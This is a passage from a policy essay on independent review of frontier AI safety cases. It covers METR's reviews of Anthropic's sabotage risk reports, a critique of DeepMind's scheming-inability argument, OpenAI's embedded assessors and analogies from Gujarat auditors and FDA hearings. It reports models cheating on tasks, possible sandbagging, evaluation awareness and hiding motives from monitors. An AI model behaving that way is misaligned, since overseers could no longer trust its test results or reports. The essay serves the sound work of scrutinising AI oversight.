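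The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving the work without checking it properly. Independent review doesn't help much if the reviewer isn't looking for faults.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their authors already believe. They see this risk in AI, where developers usually test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers rely both on tests and on decisions they made throughout the design.

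Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for making safety cases more rigorous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers go through every step of the argument and list the doubts, called defeaters. The developer must remove each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers can also write a *counter-case*, a structured argument with its own evidence that the safety case fails.

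Reviewers also ask whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that one model in five is unsafe, that 95% of safe models pass a certain test, and that 60% of unsafe ones also pass, perhaps because they recognise the test. A pass then lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only from 20% to about 14% (0.12 / 0.88). If just 5% of unsafe models could pass, a pass would lower it to 1.3%. A developer who reports only that the model passed leaves out the most important number, which is the share of unsafe models that would also pass.

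### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that risk to be very low but not completely negligible. The report was a rehearsal, because Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 fell below the ability threshold at which its policy would require such an argument. Customers had been using the model since May.

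Anthropic's main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then considered nine routes to harm, such as planting weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the report and saw evidence that the public did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received: the unredacted report, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, the evidence behind Anthropic's threshold decision, and a draft of the internal team's review. METR judged the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material on how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models. Anthropic added a short account to the public version.

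METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad intentions in its reasoning, the text it produces before answering. A model penalised for this might keep the intention but stop writing it down. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

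This correction is the best evidence that the review was worth doing. METR exposed the mistake just by asking a follow-up question, which did not require it to act as an opponent. Some other answers were harder to check, and METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. It wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published.

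METR still had three significant objections to the final version:

- The model might hide a bad motive without any written reasoning, because hiding a simple motive isn't a complex task.
- Evaluation awareness might have distorted the behaviour tests more than Anthropic allowed.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models.

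METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. According to Bowman and colleagues, the internal team also agreed with the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but didn't accept every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

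The two endorsements count for somewhat less than two independent ones, because METR received the internal team's draft early in its own review. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the main risks before reading anyone else's.

### METR's two reviews in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and sent METR a report on its sabotage risk on February 11. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. It also checked the report's five redactions and found that publishing the redacted text would have had some downside for Anthropic and helped the public little in understanding the risk. However, METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one redaction.

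METR's first major objection was that Anthropic's behaviour tests might miss serious problems, because many used artificial scenarios that a model could recognise. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models.

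The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had at first called this likely, and two had thought it was already possible. As METR understood it in March, these five changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them about their answers.

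METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report by March 3, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The two significant objections concerned gaps in Anthropic's explanation, so the revision improved the argument without changing the model. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on March 12 and advised people to read the review of the original report. Publishing both is a good practice for any company to copy, because outsiders who see only a review of the corrected text can't tell how many mistakes the developer made without help.

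METR's other 2026 review covered one section of a broader risk report that Anthropic issued in February. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. The argument relied on the same survey, and this time METR saw the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%. The survey's opening line also told staff that the results would help to rule the danger in or out.

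METR then learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. It called Anthropic's summary of the survey inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. METR had missed this in its earlier review, which suggests that a second round of questions can be worth the time even for a careful reviewer.

Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR (2026) also raised the more basic objection that a model could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field.

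In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three rounds of criticism had not changed the rating. The increase doesn't show that METR was wrong to accept "very low" for Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had built more capable models by then.

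### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. If a model needs both and lacks either one, it can't cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to dispute the premises.

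Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which severe harm had not required stealth. Two of them each began with a single faulty software update that ordinary controls failed to stop. In 2012, an update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

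The CrowdStrike incident is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls well short of the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues themselves set for severe economic harm. Both incidents undermine one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had backed this claim mostly with an analogy between AI models and human employees. Because both incidents were accidents, they don't directly refute a claim about scheming.

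The reviewers also found that DeepMind's main claim was much broader than its evidence. The table shows how their objections narrow it.

| DeepMind's claim | Objection | What the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned | DeepMind mostly discussed scheming and didn't define severe harm | A claim about scheming, with a stated level of harm |
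| This holds for internal deployment | "Internal" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | A claim about named teams, tools and oversight |
| The model lacks the necessary stealth and awareness | DeepMind tested the model without the memory, tools and other software it might have at work | The model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests |
| The conclusion covers immediate successors for four months | DeepMind was working to improve some of the same abilities | A claim that expires when specified test results change |

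Barrett and colleagues rated the test results as moderate support for the narrow claim about DeepMind's own tasks and weak support for the claim about real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numerical weights because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

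The reviewers may have judged the document too harshly. They assessed it as the basis for a release decision but couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They also criticized it for breaking the conventions of a notation associated with Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review. DeepMind could reasonably dismiss some of those complaints. It is harder to dismiss the complaints that the document doesn't define the harm or specify the deployment, because without those details nobody can say what would prove the claim false.

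The six reviewers first read the paper separately, and their combined notes contained many of the objections they later developed in detail. A company with little time could get a good part of the benefit from that first step alone.

Because the reviewers had to guess at missing information, they ask developers to state which decision the safety case supports, what counts as harm, which tools and safeguards the system includes, who will use it, and what would make the case expire. They also ask for the developer's own hazard analysis and its view of the weakest parts of the argument. If some evidence must stay secret, they ask the developer to say that it exists, explain its role and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

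DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review was otherwise a single round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it.

### After release

| Review | Model's release | Review published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | October 28, 2025 | about 5 months |
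| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | March 12, 2026 | about 5 weeks |
| METR on automated research by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 8, 2026 | about 3 months |
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 (experimental version) | April 27, 2026 | about 13 months |

The review of DeepMind's safety case came out long after the four months the case covered, too late to inform any decision about that model. It may still help DeepMind write a better safety case.

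METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage by Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that evidence, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show what it would have concluded in January.

Earlier reviews look feasible. METR sent Anthropic the first draft of its Opus 4.6 review two weeks after receiving the report. The DeepMind review took three months, but its six reviewers spent only about one day a week on it, or about four person-months in total. Six people working full time could finish that in roughly three weeks if they could divide the work well.

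Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't require outside review before executives approve a risk report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information important for judging the risk. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

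### Reviewing an argument and building one

METR distinguishes between criticising a developer's case and making an independent assessment. A reviewer starts from the developer's list of dangers and evidence, while an assessor decides which dangers to study and builds its own case that the system is safe or unsafe. METR tried independent assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

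A reviewer can easily miss a problem outside the assigned pages. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic later disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with such weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap existed throughout METR's first two reviews. If Anthropic's staff didn't yet know about it, the report couldn't have mentioned it, and a reviewer of the weapons sections might have missed it too. Someone with access to the systems would have had a better chance of finding it.

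Direct testing can also reveal weaknesses that are hard to see on paper. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents and found weaknesses, though they would be very hard for current models to exploit (METR, 2026).

### What an opponent would add

In its review of automated research, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, then supplied better evidence from elsewhere and agreed with the conclusion. An opponent with a duty to argue against the developer's conclusion would not have done this, but METR had no such duty. Its approach was honest and useful, but it spared Anthropic from having to prove its own case. An adjudicator who placed the burden of proof on Anthropic would have ruled the claim unproven, and the company would have had to find the missing evidence itself.

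The duty to argue would also have drawbacks. METR dropped objections when Anthropic's private answers satisfied it, whereas an advocate would have had a reason to keep pressing them. Anthropic might also have been less open with someone whose job was to defeat it. A company that appoints an opponent therefore needs a firm disclosure rule, because it can no longer rely on voluntary openness.

To counter the developer's bias, Barrett and colleagues tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases. But the same six people argued against the safety case and assessed it. If different people did those jobs, DeepMind would have a neutral assessor to respond to. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", but these were originally proposed as replacements for safety cases. A counter-case that accompanies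 a safety case avoids that problem.

An opponent would also need to run its own tests. METR's evidence of cheating came partly from runs it did itself, and that evidence was harder to answer than a complaint about Anthropic's wording. An opponent would need early access to the model to run such tests before a release.

The largest difference is that adjudication would produce a ruling. METR labels an objection "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, but the label doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, and the company's executives still decide. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

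A company could start by agreeing that whenever an outside reviewer finds a critical problem, it will delay the release until a neutral panel has heard both sides. None of METR's final reviews contained a critical objection, but METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information about automated research, and would have called some of its objections critical if Anthropic couldn't provide enough. Some of that evidence came from months of public use, so the rule might well have delayed Opus 4.6 if METR had reviewed the same argument before release.

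## Who pays, appoints and admits the reviewer

Somebody has to choose the outside critic or neutral panel, pay them and give them access to the evidence. If the company under review does all of this, it can favour people who go easy on it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. For the plants in the experiment, this means hiring and paying a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports.

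*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 240 that kept the usual arrangement and a group of 233 with a reformed one. The reform had four parts:

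1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it got.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

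Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, in a range where the re-checks found only 19%. They were apparently inventing readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

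The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row is calculated from the other two rows and assumes that auditors passed every reading that should have passed.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Reported passes that were genuine, at best | 66% | 92% |

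Under the usual arrangement, then, at least a third of the passes were false. The reform cut false passes by about 80%.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of that difference came from a few very dirty plants under the usual arrangement, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with under 10% for plants just over the limit. Plants seem to have responded to more honest reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

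### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment or re-checking contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all three at once. The bonus started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

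Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme. It also can't be due simply to the firms having more money, since they could have spent it on either kind of audit.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can pocket the difference or pass it back to the plant. If there are re-checks but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor can still win business by being known as lenient. This is economic reasoning rather than a finding, but it is a good reason to doubt that an AI company could fix the problem by paying its chosen reviewer through a foundation.

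Re-checking should be easier for AI than for factory emissions in one respect, because a stored version of a model stays the same while emissions vary from day to day. A second group could repeat a fifth of the first group's tests under nearly identical conditions, but it couldn't re-check a judgement such as "the risk is very low" in the same way.

Random assignment would be harder for AI reviewers than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were at work in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer groups can review a frontier model, and they would need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning a client's books is expensive, and that probably applies to AI reviewers too.

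### The assessors OpenAI admitted

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. They will look at whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show up in a model's reasoning.

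*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two other assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may be useful, but an assessor whose main audience is the development team is closer to a consultant than to an independent reviewer.

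Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

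Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) stated that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

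That promise removes the most direct incentive, but auditors in Gujarat also had reason to please plants that might hire them again, and assessors who take no money can still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. A harsh report in January could therefore hurt Transluce's chances of getting that access, even though it isn't being paid.

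OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

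Transluce first takes a disagreement with OpenAI to its contact at the company, then to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is one of the two who don't, so the committee is somewhat more independent than the board as a whole. It is still OpenAI's own committee, and an assessor in a dispute has no outside body to appeal to.

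**Publication.** Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has a similar arrangement, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, though a long enough delay would keep the finding from the public until after a launch.

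Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the committee receives the full report. This is the most serious restriction for a release decision, because a model awaiting release is an internal model. If OpenAI cancelled another launch, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public still wouldn't see the outside evidence for or against the decision.

OpenAI's arrangement includes little of the Gujarat reform. OpenAI chooses the assessors and controls their access, and no second group repeats a sample of their tests. Still, a lenient report would damage the assessors' reputations if its flaws came out. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can improve auditing, especially where there are few auditors, but note that it hasn't kept reporting reliable in the United States without regulatory oversight.

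### The critics' objections and OpenAI's reply

Several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

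OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

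A narrow assignment with good access can produce a definite answer, and METR's look at one training run may well find more than a quick tour of the whole company would. But an assessor who can only request documents has to know that they exist, a difficulty the adversarial side also had in Block and Parker's experiments. An outsider would be likely to hear of such documents through Slack messages and unplanned conversations.

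Six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed the main dangers: such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. The right to describe publicly what OpenAI withheld helps with access, but it does not make anyone act on a finding. The Gujarat plants cleaned up only where the regulator was likely to punish them.

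### What happens to internal critics

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during its work on an incident that summer. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and Jasmine Wang co-led the safety-case programme.

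The grounds for the dismissals are in dispute. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information for a news article about less monitorable model designs. Korbak and Balesni say they dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs and followed the company's norms while OpenAI was still writing some of the relevant policies. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for that access to be removed, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also mention a rumour about a leaked board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

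The letter can't prove that OpenAI dismissed anyone for criticising its safety work. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a warning against self-regulation, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral.

The letter is better evidence for the narrower point that OpenAI's rules on outside contact may be unclear to staff. Two of the three describe contact with outsiders that they believed was permitted. If other employees can't tell what is allowed, they will probably say less to an assessor, even if all three dismissals were justified. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise on embedded auditors. Written rules would take little effort, and they should state what an employee may tell an assessor without asking first and protect an appointed critic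 from dismissal for doing the job.

### A profession of AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to examine a whole company rather than one model, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
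- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

OpenAI's pilots probably give assessors better access than level 1 implies, but each covers too little of the company to count as a level 2 audit.

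An adjudicator deciding on a release could use the labels to set requirements, for example by accepting a level 1 audit for a small update but requiring level 2 for a much more capable model. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would prevent a company from relying on an old report after changing the model.

To protect independence, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it also repeated a sample of the auditors' tests, it could do the job the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

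The proposal doesn't settle who should pay, and only calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from compulsory audits. That is a reason to have people from outside the auditing profession write the rules on payment, but not a reason to dismiss the proposal.

### Audits required by law

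An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside review by declining to invite a reviewer.

But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and auditors still invented their figures, even though plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Compulsory audits can make the problem worse if they create demand for the cheapest acceptable report. Illinois's scheme would be stronger if the state assigned the auditors, or at least paid someone to repeat part of their work. An annual audit also won't coincide with most release decisions, so a new model could reach the public months before an auditor examines it.

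### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Under the board's charter, the trustees formally appoint its members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content. Meta therefore can't punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding members' pay or dismissing the members who made it. The money in the trust will eventually run out, however, so the board still depends partly on the company's goodwill.

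The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless carrying them out would break the law. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. A panel reviewing an AI system's interim suspension could likewise leave the suspension in place and set a deadline for a full decision.

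The board can only advise on general policy, although Meta must respond to its recommendations. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, the board had no power to stop it. The board published an open letter about AI oversight in October 2026, but an AI company would need to change the board's structure before copying it. Releasing a model affects everyone who uses it, so it resembles a change of policy more than a decision about one post. A company that copied Meta's division of powers would give its panel a binding vote on small matters and leave launch decisions to its executives.

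The table compares the designs. A dash marks a term that the discussion above doesn't cover.

| Design | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who admits the reviewer | Who may publish | Who may dismiss the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual arrangement | The plant | The plant | The plant, under a legal duty | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The plant can hire another firm, and the regulator can strike one off |
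| Gujarat, reformed | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant, under a legal duty | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The regulator, but not the plant |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models | OpenAI can decline to invite it back |
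| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, but with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Undecided | The company, with access that depends on the assurance level | The auditor or the company, in summary or redacted form | An oversight body can revoke accreditation |
| Illinois, from 2028 | – | – | The company, under a legal duty | – | – |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The trustees formally appoint members | Meta, through a trust | Meta, under the charter | The board | The trustees, but not over a content decision |

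## Drug withdrawal hearings at the US Food and Drug Administration

Drug withdrawal hearings at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are probably the closest existing model for a contested rollback of an AI system. Unlike an AI company, a drug maker can't choose its reviewers or keep them out, because the FDA licenses each drug. When FDA scientists wanted to withdraw a drug that the agency had approved early, on provisional evidence, the maker could demand a hearing. The scientists argued for withdrawal, the company argued against it, and the head of the agency ruled.

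FDA has completed two hearings of this kind, on Avastin for breast cancer and on Makena for preventing premature birth. Each drug's manufacturer lost, but kept its approval while FDA decided, which took 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena.

### The procedure

Both drugs had *accelerated approval*. FDA grants this for serious conditions when a drug affects something measurable, such as tumour growth, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the maker must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial doesn't confirm it, FDA may withdraw the approval. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the steps as they stood for Makena:

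1. The director of FDA's drug centre, the division that reviews most medicines, sends the maker a notice proposing withdrawal and giving the grounds.
2. The maker has 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data.
3. The commissioner, who heads FDA, grants the hearing and appoints a presiding officer. This officer settles disputes over documents and prepares the questions for a panel of outside experts.
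4. Both sides file written arguments.
5. Each side presents its case at a public hearing. The presiding officer, the panel and up to three representatives from each side may question the speakers.
6. The panel discusses the questions and votes, but its votes are only advice.
7. The presiding officer reports, both sides may reply in writing, and the commissioner decides.

The panels mainly considered whether the follow-up trials confirmed the benefit, whether anyone had shown that the drug was effective, and, if the answers were no, whether FDA should keep the approval while the maker ran another trial. FDA's panels advise on both the facts and the policy but vote on them separately, whereas Kantrowitz's science court would have ruled on the facts and left the policy to officials.

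The wording of the question about effectiveness determines who has the burden of proof. According to the Avastin hearing notice in the Federal Register (2011), the statute refers to evidence that a drug is "not safe or effective", while FDA's regulation refers to evidence that it is "not shown to be safe or effective". FDA used the regulation's wording, so inconclusive evidence counted against the drug's maker.

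### Keeping the advocates away from the decision-maker

The drug centre's scientists and the commissioner work for the same agency, and would normally discuss a difficult drug in private. *Separation of functions* prevents this by barring staff who argue a case from advising the person who decides it. Under FDA's general rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the centre's representatives may not discuss the case privately with the commissioner's office until the commissioner has ruled. The commissioner can still get advice from staff elsewhere in the agency, or use a public filing to name people from the centre as advisers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also bars the company and other outsiders from private contact with the decision-makers.

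The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) states that separation of functions "will not apply" to withdrawals of accelerated approval. FDA applied it in the Avastin case anyway, as a matter of policy. In the Makena case, the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had already dealt with the drug while at the centre, and FDA's chief scientist took over her role.

The separation between the advocates and the decision-maker is limited because both work for FDA and share its reputation. FDA also ended the separation shortly before the final Makena decision so that the commissioner's office and the drug centre could plan the next steps, according to *Accelerated Approval*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet. Someone had to prepare for the withdrawal, but it would have been safer to wait until the decision was signed.

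An AI company could copy the basic rule with almost no effort or expense. The people arguing for or against a rollback would not meet privately with the executives deciding it, and would put any late evidence in a file that both sides can read.

### Avastin

In February 2008 FDA approved Genentech's drug Avastin for women whose breast cancer had spread and who hadn't yet had chemotherapy for it. They would take it with paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug. FDA's cancer panel had voted 5–4 against approval. The case for approval rested on a trial called E2100, and FDA required Genentech to confirm the result with two others, AVADO and RIBBON1. The table gives the results reported in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010).

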